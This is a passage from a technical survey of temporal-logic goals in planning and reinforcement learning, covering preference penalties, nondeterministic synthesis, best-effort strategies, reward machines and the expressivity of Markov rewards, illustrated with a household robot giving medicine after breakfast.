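When a trajectory is infinite, a planner can't wait until the end to count the violated preferences. Rahmani and O'Kane (2020), in *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, consider a robot that entertains the residents of a retirement home. It must keep visiting both common rooms forever. It also has LTL preferences, ranked by importance, such as juggling again and again.

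With *n* preferences ranked from most to least important, violating the one at rank *i* adds a penalty of *n*^(*n*−*i*). For three preferences, the penalties are 9, 3 and 1, so the planner never violates a preference to satisfy less important ones.

The method looks for a *lasso*, a finite path followed by a loop that the robot repeats forever. It combines the map of the home with an automaton for the mission and one for each wish. An automaton with no matching transition moves to a trap state, where it can never accept. The other automata continue, so a broken wish adds its penalty without ending the search. The planner finds groups of combined states in which every state can reach every other. A loop can visit all the states in a group, so it satisfies every wish whose automaton has an accepting state there. The planner picks the group with the lowest total penalty among those that satisfy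 the mission.

A loop through the whole group may be very long, so the robot may wander for hours between two visits. Rahmani and O'Kane prove that finding the shortest lasso among the most preferred ones is computationally hard, and so is approximating its length within any constant factor. They use a greedy method that finds short lassos but doesn't guarantee their length. The number of combined states is also a problem, because each wish multiplies it. Ten wishes with three automaton states each would multiply it by 59,049.

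### Telling the user which wishes conflict

When a plan breaks W1, the family can see which wish the planner gave up, but not whether any plan could have kept it or what prevented that. Suppose the doctor wants the man to have his medicine within 15 minutes of the start. As before, cooking takes 15 minutes and every other step takes one. The robot can give the medicine at minute 3 if it skips breakfast. To keep W1, it has to reach the kitchen (minute 2), turn the stove on (minute 3) and cook (minute 18), so it can't give the medicine until minute 19, after the deadline.

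W1 and the deadline therefore conflict, although the robot can satisfy either one alone. A useful explanation would identify this conflict and state that the deadline is four minutes too early. The family might then ask the doctor to allow 19 minutes, or serve a cold breakfast. A planner that only weighs the penalties drops one of the two wishes without telling the family.

Looking at pairs isn't always enough. Suppose an obstacle in the hall adds four minutes to that route, and the deadline is now minute 20:

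| Wishes to keep | How | Medicine given at |
|---|---|---|
| W1 and the deadline | through the nursery, breakfast first | minute 19 |
| W2 and the deadline | through the hall, medicine first | minute 7 |
| W1 and W2 | through the hall, breakfast first | minute 23 |

The three wishes form a *minimal conflict*, a set that no plan can satisfy in full but that becomes achievable if any one wish is removed. Rebecca Eifler and colleagues have used such conflicts to explain plans. If the family asks why the plan enters the nursery, the explanation is that every plan that avoids it either misses the deadline or gives the medicine before breakfast.

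To find all minimal conflicts, a planner can treat the wishes in each subset as hard requirements and check whether a plan exists. If a subset is achievable, so is every smaller subset of it, which lets the planner skip many checks. But ten wishes still have 1,024 subsets, and to show that a subset is impossible, the planner has to rule out every plan.

When no trajectory satisfies an LTL formula, other methods suggest how to revise it. Rahmani and O'Kane describe one by Fainekos that also explains why the formula can't be satisfied. They also cite a proof that finding the closest achievable specification is NP-hard. The family might not choose the closest one, since moving the deadline by three minutes and letting the robot past the sleeping baby are both small changes to the formula.

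## Trajectory goals when actions have uncertain outcomes

So far every action has had a single outcome, so each plan has had a single trajectory. Now suppose the robot sometimes burns an egg. Each attempt to cook uses one egg and either puts breakfast on the table or ruins the meal. This makes the domain nondeterministic, but it is still *fully observable* because the robot can see which outcome occurred. The right next action depends on how the last attempt turned out, so the robot needs a strategy rather than a fixed list of actions, and one strategy can produce many trajectories.

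### What it means to satisfy the goal

Let the goal be that the man gets his medicine, and gets it after breakfast (W1). The robot is already in the kitchen with the stove on, and each attempt to cook succeeds with probability 0.8. There are three common standards for a strategy:

- It is a *strong solution* if every trajectory it can produce ends and satisfies the goal.
- It is a *strong cyclic solution* if every *fair* trajectory does. A trajectory is fair if, whenever the robot repeats an action in the same state forever, each possible outcome keeps occurring.
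- It meets a *probability requirement* if the chance of satisfying the goal is at least a given number. One can also ask for the strategy with the highest chance.

Which of these the robot can meet depends on what is in the kitchen:

| Supplies | Strategy | Strong? | Strong cyclic? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one egg and some bread | cook the egg; if it burns, serve bread; then give the medicine | yes | yes | 1 |
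| unlimited eggs | cook until an attempt succeeds, then give the medicine | no | yes | 1 |
| two eggs | cook up to twice; give the medicine if breakfast is served | no | no | 0.96 |

With unlimited eggs, the robot could in principle keep burning eggs forever, but the fairness assumption rules out that trajectory. With two eggs, it burns both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the strategy succeeds 96 per cent of the time. This is good enough for a family that requires 95 per cent but not for one that requires 99.

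Fairness is a reasonable assumption if the failures are independent. But if the eggs burn because the thermostat is broken, the robot will keep cooking and the man will never get his medicine. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) treats fairness as one of many assumptions that a user can state about the environment. The strategy then has to satisfy the goal on every trajectory that meets the assumption. For example, if the family assumes that the robot never burns more than three eggs in a row, four eggs are enough.

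Trajectory goals require a careful definition of "fair". Suppose the robot must flip a pancake successfully three times in a row, and the state records only whether the latest flip worked. The sequence "good, good, bad, bad", repeated forever, is fair by the definition above, because both outcomes occur infinitely often after a good flip and after a bad one. But it never contains three good flips in a row. If each flip has a fixed, nonzero chance of working, the robot will eventually make three good flips in a row with probability 1. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) defines the version of the problem in which a strategy must satisfy the goal with probability 1.

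### A game on the product of domain and automaton

To find a strategy, planners combine the domain with a deterministic automaton for the goal. Each state of this *product* pairs a state of the house with a state of the automaton. The planner then treats the problem as a game. The robot picks an action, an opponent called the environment picks one of that action's outcomes, and both states in the pair are updated. The robot wins if the automaton reaches an accepting state.

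The planner solves the game backwards. It marks all accepting states, then marks every state that has an action whose outcomes *all* lead to marked states, and repeats this until nothing changes. If the initial state ends up marked, there is a strong solution, and the robot follows it by always choosing the action that led the planner to mark the current state. The robot doesn't have to remember anything else about the past, because the automaton state already records what matters for the goal.

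With two eggs and no bread, the planner first marks the states in which the man has had his medicine after breakfast, and then those in which breakfast is on the table but he hasn't yet had the medicine. It can't mark any more states after that, because with one egg left, cooking may leave no eggs and no breakfast, and the robot can't win from that state. If there were bread in the kitchen, the robot would have a winning action in that state too.

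The same product works when outcomes have probabilities. A state's value is the highest chance of success that any available action gives, and an action's chance of success is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. With one egg this gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and with two it gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

### Why the automaton has to be deterministic

In classical planning, a nondeterministic automaton is enough to represent a trajectory goal, because the whole trajectory is known in advance and the planner can choose transitions to match it. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the right transition may depend on an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

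Suppose there is one egg, and the robot should phone the man's daughter if breakfast fails, and only then:

`(F breakfast ∧ G ¬phone) ∨ (G ¬breakfast ∧ F phone)`

The robot can guarantee this by cooking the egg and phoning if it burns. But a nondeterministic automaton may choose at the start which half of the formula to check, and the egg may then burn after it has chosen the first half or turn out fine after it has chosen the second. In a game on this automaton, the robot would have to commit to a half before cooking, so it would appear to have no winning strategy. A deterministic automaton follows both halves until the outcome is known.

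When actions have uncertain outcomes, the larger automata for LTLf make planning computationally demanding. The table gives the complexity of finding strong or strong cyclic solutions. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* explains that complexity in the goal is measured by fixing the domain and letting only the formula grow, while complexity in the domain is measured by fixing the formula and letting only the domain grow.

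| Goal | As the domain grows | As the goal grows |
|---|---|---|
| final state | exponential time | polynomial time |
| PPLTL | exponential time | exponential time |
| LTLf | exponential time | double-exponential time |

The running time is exponential in the size of the domain because the number of possible states is. Solving the game takes polynomial time in the size of the product. With nine propositions and a formula with five subformulas, the product has up to about 16,000 states for PPLTL and about 2.2 trillion for LTLf. These are worst cases, and *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) notes that the double-exponential growth is rare in practice.

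Planners can also handle PPLTL goals without building the automaton. De Giacomo and colleagues' 2022 compilation, which adds propositions such as `served-before` and `broken-before`, works unchanged when actions have several possible outcomes. It produces a nondeterministic problem with a final-state goal, which existing planners such as MyND can solve.

### Strategies for tasks that never end

In LTLf synthesis, a strategy succeeds as soon as the trajectory so far satisfies the formula. W2, "never in the nursery while the baby sleeps", is already true at the start, so on its own it doesn't constrain the robot. For a robot that stays in service, the family can combine two of the earlier PPLTL+ formulas into `∀ ¬(nursery ∧ asleep) ∧ ∃ medicine`, which requires the robot to obey W2 permanently.

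Synthesis is easier for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ than for ordinary LTL because each formula inside a quantifier gets a deterministic automaton for *finite* trajectories. For `∃Φ`, the robot has succeeded permanently once this automaton accepts, and for `∀Φ`, it has failed permanently once the automaton rejects. De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) study combinations of these two forms, using the fact that the overall verdict eventually stops changing. Once the combined automaton is built, solving the game takes time proportional to the automaton's size. In their tests, synthesis was about as fast as for LTLf. The dock rule, `∀∃ dock`, leads to games that are harder to solve.

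### Doing one's best

With two eggs there is no strong solution, so a planner that looks only for strong solutions reports failure, even though it is still worth trying to cook. In *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) look instead for a *best-effort* strategy, a notion that Aminof and colleagues had introduced a few years earlier.

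One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against. It strictly dominates the other if the other doesn't also dominate it. For example, cooking at most one egg succeeds only if the first egg turns out well. Cooking up to two also succeeds if the first burns and the second doesn't, so it strictly dominates cooking at most one. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it. A best-effort strategy always exists, and if a strong solution exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the strong solutions.

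To compute a best-effort strategy, the planner solves two games on the product of the planning domain and the goal automaton. Solving the first gives the states from which the robot can force success, and solving the second gives those from which it can succeed if the outcomes are favourable. The robot follows the first game's strategy wherever it can force success, and the second game's strategy where success is possible but can't be forced. Everywhere else it may take any available action.

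Solving the extra game adds little computing time. On problems in which a robot lines up objects next to a person who may interfere, De Giacomo and colleagues found that a best-effort strategy took 10 to 15 per cent longer to compute than one that relies on favourable outcomes. Their method also handled one object and 1,000 locations, whereas an earlier method that first rewrites the whole domain as an LTLf formula handled at most six locations.

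"Best effort" is a weaker requirement than the name may suggest, though. It doesn't take probabilities into account. If the robot has one egg and can either fry it, which usually works, or bake it, which usually doesn't, both choices are best-effort, because each succeeds in some cases where the other fails. The robot also doesn't have to act quickly. In the paper's sample run for building an arch out of blocks, the robot at one point does nothing, and the person takes a block away again. Once the goal is out of reach, the robot may do anything. If both eggs burn, a best-effort strategy for "medicine after breakfast" may leave the man without his medicine.

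### "Try this, and if it fails, do that"

The family would probably want a second instruction for that case, telling the robot to try to serve breakfast and to phone the daughter if that fails. The LTLf formula about phoning doesn't require the robot to try. A robot can satisfy it by phoning immediately and never cooking, because breakfast is never served and the daughter is called.

Requiring one attempt isn't enough either. The trajectory "cook, burn the egg, phone" is fine if that was the only egg, but if there was another, the robot gave up too early. Whether the robot really tried depends on what else it could have done, which LTLf can't express. The family could add the rule "phone only when there are no eggs left" here, but they would need another rule for each new way of making breakfast.

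*Branching-time* languages describe the whole tree of possible trajectories. In CTL*, the best-known logic of this kind, `A` means "on every continuation" and `E` means "on some continuation". The formula `A G E F dock` means that from every state the robot can reach, some continuation leads back to the dock.

In 2002, Ugo Dal Lago, Marco Pistore and Paolo Traverso introduced EaGLe, a goal language with operators that express the intention behind a goal. `DoReach` requires a strategy that guarantees a condition, `TryReach` requires a best effort to reach it, and `Fail` specifies what to do when an earlier goal has become impossible. In EaGLe, the family's instruction is `TryReach breakfast Fail DoReach phone`.

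Chitta Baral and Jicheng Zhao argued in 2006 that even CTL* can't express many natural goals of this sort, because its formulas can describe continuations but not whether some strategy would guarantee a condition from a given point. They added quantifiers over strategies, so a user can write "if some strategy guarantees breakfast from this point, serve it; otherwise keep it possible". Users of such languages can state more precisely what they mean by trying, but they have to think about strategies they will never see carried out, which is harder than describing a good course of events.

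### When only some of the goals are achievable

A user can also assign values to several goals and ask for as much value as possible, instead of naming a fallback. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) shows that "as much as possible" has more than one meaning when outcomes are uncertain. In its example, a robot should visit five rooms of equal value. One path always leads to Room 1. On the other, a switch outside the robot's control sends it either towards Rooms 2 and 3 or towards Rooms 4 and 5. From Room 2, the robot can go to Rooms 4 and 5 instead of Room 3.

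| Version | What it maximises | What the robot does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| max-guarantee | the total value of the goals it can promise in advance | goes to Room 1 | 1 |
| max-observation | the total value it achieves in the worst case, whichever goals these are | takes the path with the switch | 2 |
| incremental max-observation | the same worst-case value, reconsidered after every history | takes the path with the switch, and goes from Room 2 to Rooms 4 and 5 | 2 at first, 3 from Room 2 |

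Max-guarantee suits goals that are useful only if someone can rely on them, such as a dose of medicine that the daughter would otherwise come round to give. All three versions start from the product of the automata for all goals. The incremental version begins with the highest total value and works down, reusing the winning states it has already found, so it considers each state and action only once and runs in time linear in the size of the product. In the experiments, the incremental version was about as fast as plain max-observation and sometimes faster. Both basic problems are in the same complexity class as ordinary LTLf synthesis.

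But a worst-case value doesn't reward a strategy for attempting something that might fail. Suppose the medicine is worth 1, having breakfast first is worth 0.5, and there are two eggs. If the robot cooks first, in the worst case both eggs burn, and it achieves 1 by then giving the medicine. It also achieves 1 if it gives the medicine immediately. Both strategies are optimal under all three versions, although the family would surely want the robot to cook first. A best-effort strategy for "breakfast, then medicine" would cook, but wouldn't necessarily give the medicine if both eggs burned. The family wants a guarantee that the robot will give the medicine, and a best effort to make breakfast first. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) works in this direction, with goals in several tiers. It builds on the fact that a best-effort strategy adapts when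 a lucky outcome makes it possible to guarantee a goal, and from then on guarantees it.

### When a new goal arrives halfway

*Incremental synthesis* deals with goals that arrive while the robot is already working. Despite its name, it isn't about raising a guarantee. Suppose the robot has to air the kitchen and then give the medicine. It has just aired the kitchen and closed the window when the family asks it to fetch the post as well. If the robot planned from scratch for the original goal and the new one, it would have to air the kitchen again.

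De Giacomo and colleagues therefore require the new strategy to satisfy the old goal from the original start, counting the steps already taken, and the new goal from the current step onward. The robot keeps an automaton for each goal and advances each one at every step. When a new goal arrives, the robot translates only that goal into an automaton, combines it with the stored ones and solves the resulting game.

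The robot could instead progress the old formula, as TLPlan does, and translate the result again. Progression can make a formula exponentially longer, but the paper proves that the smallest automaton for the progressed formula never has more states than the smallest one for the original. Repeated translation is still slow. In a test with one plant to look after, the robot added all 30 goals at an average of 9 seconds each using stored automata, but only 19 goals at an average of 155 seconds each using retranslation. With ten plants, it added 15 goals using stored automata and 10 using retranslation.

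If no strategy can satisfy both old and new goals, the method detects the conflict, but the family has to decide whether to drop the new request or one of the old ones.

### Comparing probabilities without a complete ranking

Preferences make planning with uncertain outcomes harder still. Even if the family can rank trajectories, each strategy produces a probability distribution over them, so the planner has to compare distributions. If every trajectory had a numerical value, the planner could compare the strategies' average values. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, ask what to do when the ranking is only partial.

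Suppose the family likes it best if the robot keeps both W1 and W2, and least if it keeps neither, but can't say which is better if it keeps only one. Two strategies have the following chances (the numbers come from an abstract example in the paper):

| Outcome | Strategy P | Strategy Q |
|---|---|---|
| keeps both | 0 | 0.3 |
| keeps only W1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| keeps only W2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| keeps neither | 0.2 | 0.5 |

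To compare them, one looks at sets of outcomes that are closed upwards: if a set contains an outcome, it also contains everything better. Leaving out the empty set and the set of all outcomes, there are four:

| Set of outcomes | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| keeps both | 0 | 0.3 |
| keeps W1, with or without W2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| keeps W2, with or without W1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| keeps at least one | 0.8 | 0.5 |

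Under the *strong* order, one strategy is better than another if its probability is at least as high for every set and higher for at least one. Q has the higher probability in the first row and P has the higher probability in the last, so neither is better.

Rahmani and colleagues also consider two less cautious orders. The *weak* order uses only sets of the form "this outcome or anything at least as good", which leaves out the last row, so Q ranks higher. The *weak\** order uses sets of the form "anything except this outcome and those below it", which leaves out the first row, so P ranks higher. If the ranking of outcomes is complete, all three orders agree.

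In this example, the choice of order determines how P and Q are ranked. They are equally likely to keep W1 and equally likely to keep W2, so a PDDL3-style sum of penalties gives both the same average, whatever the weights. They differ only in how likely they are to keep both or neither. The weak order favours a strategy with a better chance of a perfect morning, and the weak\* order favours one with less risk of a completely bad morning. Both orders therefore add a preference that isn't in the family's partial ranking, while the strong order leaves P and Q unranked.

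To find strategies that no other strategy beats, the method combines the automata for the goals into one automaton, which has groups of states arranged by preference instead of accepting states. If a trajectory satisfies several goals, only the most preferred of them count. The planner then forms the product of this automaton and the domain. For each set in the chosen order, one objective is to maximise the probability of ending in that set. A strategy is unbeaten if no other strategy raises one of these probabilities without lowering another. The method assumes that every strategy eventually stops.

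There are usually too many unbeaten strategies to compute them all. In the researchers' case study, a robot bee with a limited battery pollinates flowers while rain and a bird interfere, and they select a strategy by weighting the objectives. A family that did the same would have to say how much a higher chance of keeping both wishes is worth compared with a higher chance of keeping at least one, instead of how bad it is to break W1.

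## Trajectory goals as rewards

One measure of a strategy's quality is its chance of satisfying a formula. People who build learning agents more often use a reward, a number the agent receives after each action and whose total it tries to maximize.

### Discounted rewards and forgotten breakfasts

The standard model, the *Markov decision process*, has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for that step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A trajectory's *return* is *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, and the problem is to find the strategy, or *policy*, with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. In reinforcement learning, the agent isn't given the probabilities and learns by trial and error which actions lead to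 high returns.

"Markov" means that probabilities and rewards depend only on the current step, not on what came before. This is a problem for W1 if the state records everything except whether the robot has served breakfast. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen, the stove is on and the kitchen is already dirty. Cooking then leaves the state unchanged, so the reward for giving the medicine is the same whether or not the man has been served.

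The family could try paying for the cooking instead. Let *c* be the reward for cooking in this state, and *M* the return from giving the medicine and whatever follows. A robot that cooks *k* times and then gives the medicine gets

*c*(1 + γ + … + γ^(*k*−1)) + γ^*k* *M* = 10*c* + 0.9^*k* (*M* − 10*c*) for γ = 0.9.

If *M* is larger than 10*c*, the robot does best to give the medicine immediately. If *M* is smaller, it does best to cook forever. No choice of *c* and *M* makes it strictly best to cook once and then give the medicine.

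In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove proposed describing the rewarded behaviour in temporal logic with past operators and adding to the state the facts needed to evaluate the formula. If `serve` and `give` are true at the steps where the robot does these things, the family can attach a reward of 1 to `give ∧ Y O serve`. As in the PPLTL compilation, the only extra fact needed is whether the robot served breakfast at an earlier step. Once the state includes this fact, the reward is Markov and ordinary methods apply.

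### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, let the user write the memory directly as a finite-state machine that pays out rewards. A *simple reward machine* has a finite set of states *U*, an initial state, some terminal states, and two functions. Given the current machine state and the events of the latest step, one function returns the next machine state and the other returns a number, the reward. A separate *labelling function* detects the events. This machine pays for giving the medicine after breakfast:

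| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | breakfast | served | 0 |
| waiting | medicine | failed (end) | 0 |
| served | medicine | done (end) | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine where it is and pays nothing. Never giving the medicine also satisfies W1, but earns nothing here. An episode in which the robot follows plan B looks like this:

| Action | Machine state afterwards | Reward | Weight |
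|---|---|---|---|
| go to the hall | waiting | 0 | 1 |
| go to the kitchen | waiting | 0 | 0.9 |
| turn the stove on | waiting | 0 | 0.81 |
| cook breakfast | served | 0 | 0.73 |
| turn the stove off | served | 0 | 0.66 |
| give the medicine | done | 1 | 0.59 |

The return is 0.59. Under Plan A, the robot gives the medicine third, the machine moves to "failed", and the return is 0. But a robot that leaves the stove on earns 0.66 because it gives the medicine one step earlier, so discounting rewards it for breaking W3. The family can prevent this by giving the reward of 1 only if the stove is off when the episode ends.

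In the full version of the language, each machine state supplies a reward function instead of a number, which allows for rewards such as a small penalty for the force a robot puts on its joints. In both versions, the reward is Markov over pairs of an environment state and a machine state. Like LDLf, the language cannot express conditions that require unlimited counting.

### Learning from the machine's structure

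Any learning method for Markov decision processes works on these pairs. Q-learning, for example, estimates the return for each action in each pair and updates its estimates after every step. The learner also has access to the machine's rules, which makes further shortcuts possible.

In the first shortcut, *counterfactual experiences*, the learner works out after each step what would have happened in every other machine state. If the robot gives the medicine too early, it earns 0, but the same action would have earned 1 in the machine state "served", so the robot learns from its failure what to do after breakfast. With tabular Q-learning, the method still converges to an optimal strategy if the robot keeps trying every action in every pair.

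The second shortcut is to learn a separate skill for each transition of the machine, and a higher-level strategy that chooses among them. This often speeds up learning at first, but each skill is learned without regard to what comes next. For example, a simulated office robot that has to fetch coffee and deliver it learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even if another one is closer to the office.

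*Reward shaping* adds small rewards along the way. Each state gets a number Φ, and each step earns an extra γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). If Φ is 0 at the end, these extras add up to −Φ(start) over an episode, so the best strategy stays the best. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone. In the W1 machine, Φ is −0.9 for "waiting" and −1 for "served". Giving the medicine too early now earns an extra 0.9 immediately, but this doesn't change which plan is better, because the extras add 0.9 to every completed episode. Plan A rises from 0 to 0.9 and plan B from 0.59 to 1.49.

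In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, the first two shortcuts beat plain learning on the pairs in every domain. With counterfactual experiences, a simulated cheetah learned to run about nine laps between two points per episode, compared with about six using separate skills. The plain method was no better than random on this task after 30 million steps and three days of computing. Separate skills did better on a second cheetah task, which the researchers had designed to suit that method. Shaping helped Q-learning and counterfactual experiences in the grid worlds but not in the continuous domains. The shortcuts also need more computation per step, since the learner makes an update for every machine state or transition. The learner also started with a correct machine and reliable event detection, which a household robot might not have.

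### Putting formulas into neural networks

Two papers from 2026 build LTLf into neural networks in other ways. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) train transformers to continue recorded trajectories, without new trial and error. The usual loss, *L*_D, measures how badly the network predicts the recordings. They add a second loss, *L*_φ, which measures how far the network's own trajectories are from satisfying the formula, and minimise α*L*_φ + (1 − α)*L*_D. On navigation tasks such as reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, they report that the networks satisfied the constraints more often and still earned competitive returns. The formula only influences training, so the trained network can still violate it. They leave enforcing the formula at run time to future work.

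The other paper, *DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026), addresses event detection by turning the automaton into a network layer that stores a probability for each automaton state. In W1's automaton, all the probability starts on "undecided". If a camera detects breakfast with 80 per cent confidence, "kept" gets 0.8 and "undecided" retains 0.2. If the robot then gives the medicine, the 0.2 moves to "broken". These probabilities change smoothly with the camera's output, so the rule and the rewards can be used to train the network to recognise breakfast. Umili and colleagues report better results than standard sequence networks, including transformers, on both classification and reinforcement learning.

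### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

According to the *reward hypothesis*, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this for three kinds of task: a set of acceptable strategies, an ordering of strategies, and an ordering of trajectories. For each kind, the paper identifies tasks that no Markov reward on the given states can express.

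Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. In the house, the robot could see the man every morning and evening, and each time either give him a tablet or skip it. He should get exactly one tablet a day, at either time. The state records only the time of day. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for giving and skipping in the morning, and *c* and *d* the rewards for giving and skipping in the evening.

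| Morning, evening | Acceptable? | Return for the day |
|---|---|---|
| give, skip | yes | *a* + γ*d* |
| skip, give | yes | *b* + γ*c* |
| give, give | no | *a* + γ*c* |
| skip, skip | no | *b* + γ*d* |

The first two returns and the last two have the same sum, *a* + *b* + γ(*c* + *d*). The first sum would have to be larger for each acceptable day to have a higher return than each unacceptable one, so no choice of rewards or γ can achieve this.

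The same sum also limits milder requests. If the request is for at least one tablet, the family can give a reward of 1 per tablet, which ranks the three acceptable days above the day without tablets. But it can't give those three days equal totals, because the day without tablets would then have the same total.

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description. They applied it to random sets of acceptable strategies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. Such sets became more common as the acceptable strategies differed more from one another. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a reward designed for one house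 may fail in another.

One way around this is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic strategies, some combination of rewards characterises it. For the tablets, one reward could add 1 per tablet and another subtract 1, and the agent would have to reach a minimum total for each instead of maximising a single number. With γ = 0.9, minimums of 0.9 and −1 accept exactly the two right days.

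### Learning with a guarantee

Temporal logic can easily state the tablet rule, but a learner may not be able to guarantee good results for a temporal formula. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a standard test called *PAC* ("probably approximately correct"). For any chosen margin ε and risk δ, the learner must find a strategy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. It must do this in every environment, with a number of trials that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

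They prove that an LTL formula passes the test exactly when its truth can always be decided within some fixed number of steps. "Breakfast is on the table within ten steps" passes, but `F medicine` and W2 don't.

To see why, suppose a lift has two unmarked buttons. Pressing either one usually does nothing, but with a small probability *p*, one brings the lift and the other shuts it down for good. Pressing the right button repeatedly brings the lift with probability 1, while pressing the wrong one never does. Until a robot has seen a button work, it can only guess which to press. Yang and colleagues show that a learner needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − *p*) trials to keep its chance of choosing the wrong button to at most δ. For δ = 0.1, that is 161 trials if *p* is 0.01 and about 16,000 if *p* is 0.0001. The robot doesn't know *p*, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. In tests,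 the number of trials that published learning algorithms needed also rose steeply as *p* fell.

Discounted rewards avoid this because they give little weight to the distant future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps changes the return by less than 0.01. More generally, for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps *H* such that trajectories with the same first *H* steps differ in value by at most ε. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that any objective with this property is PAC-learnable, though not necessarily with few trials, and that discounted reward machines have it.

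But the robot in front of the lift now has a different objective. If *p* is one in a million, a discounted reward of 1 for getting the lift is worth only about 0.00001 at the start, so pressing the wrong button forever counts as nearly optimal. That policy would be unacceptable to a family that needs the robot to get upstairs eventually. Yang and colleagues list other solutions, such as telling the learner the smallest probability that can occur, or accepting whatever margin it can establish in the time available.

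### What each language adds

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of strategies that the other can. They compare whole rankings, as Skalse and Abate did, because training often stops short of the best strategy. Skalse and Abate had also found practical objectives that no Markov reward can express. Subramani, Williams and colleagues consider only strategies that choose each action, possibly at random, based on the current state alone. An LTL objective ranks these strategies by their probability of satisfying a formula.

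They find that neither LTL nor reward machines can express everything the other can, and that no formalism is both dominant in expressiveness and easy to optimise with current techniques. Simple examples show some of the differences:

- **Degrees.** Three strategies reliably give the medicine after one, two and three steps. A discounted reward can rank all three. A single LTL formula is either true or false for each of their trajectories, so it must tie at least two of them.
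- **Patterns.** The tablet rule has an LTL formula and a reward machine but no Markov reward on the original states. The earlier rule of a tablet on every even day has no LTL formula, but a reward machine with two states can keep track of odd and even days.
- **"Sooner or later."** At each step the robot returns to its dock with probability *x* and otherwise waits. Under `F dock`, every strategy with *x* above 0 succeeds with probability 1, and only *x* = 0 fails. A discounted return changes continuously with *x*. If it were the same for every *x* above 0, it would also be the same at 0, so no discounted reward or reward machine can produce this ranking.

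The choice also affects how much risk the robot takes. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for success, an 80 per cent chance of success after five steps gives an expected discounted reward of 0.47, while certain success after ten steps gives only 0.35. A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula would choose the ten-step option.

### Is more memory the answer?

A common reply to these limits is that any reward becomes Markov if the state contains enough of the history. This is true for the tablets. If the state records whether the man had his tablet in the morning, the family can give a reward of 1 in the evening for giving a tablet he still needs or skipping one he doesn't. For tasks of limited length, the state could even record the whole trajectory, and the reward at the last step could be the trajectory's value, scaled up to cancel the discount. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*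 (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues' limits concern rewards that are Markov on the *same* state space.

Anyone who gives this reply therefore concedes that a reward on the original states isn't enough. Someone still has to decide what the robot should remember, and can specify it with a temporal formula or a reward machine. Recording everything would avoid the decision, but with six actions available at each step, there are about 60 million action sequences of length ten. A robot that treats each history as a new state also never returns to a state within an episode, so it can't apply what it learned there a few steps earlier. Abel and colleagues give the growth in the number of histories as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

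A formula keeps the memory smaller by merging histories whose differences are irrelevant to it, but its automaton can still be enormous, as with the forty residents' breakfasts. Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, observe that practical examples of the automaton approach typically involve only simple tasks, such as reaching one place while avoiding another. They propose tracking whether each part of a formula is true, false or still open, to give the learner more detail about its progress, but they haven't yet tested this in full experiments.

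Rewards can't express some rankings, however much the state records. More memory doesn't help with "sooner or later", because the discount causes that problem. It also doesn't help if the family cares about the odds themselves. Suppose two residents want the last egg, and the family thinks the fairest thing is for the robot to choose between them at random. The expected return of choosing at random is an average of the expected returns of always favouring one resident and always favouring the other, so it can't be higher than both. The family could reward the robot for visibly tossing a coin, since the toss would be an action in the trajectory. But if the robot makes the random choice internally, the trajectory records only who got the egg. An LTL formula has the same limitation, because the probability of satisfying it is also an average over trajectories.

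## Writing, translating and learning temporal specifications

Planners and learning agents start from a given formula. In the robot's house, a person or a program must first translate the family's wish into a formula, which the robot then follows. If the formula differs from the wish, none of the algorithms described so far will detect the difference.

Studies of this step usually compare the formula produced with a *reference formula* that an expert wrote for the same sentence. The two count as equal if exactly the same trajectories satisfy them, even if they are written differently. Agreement with the reference is easy to measure, but it shows that a formula is faithful to someone's wish only if the sentence expressed that wish and the expert understood the sentence as the person meant it.

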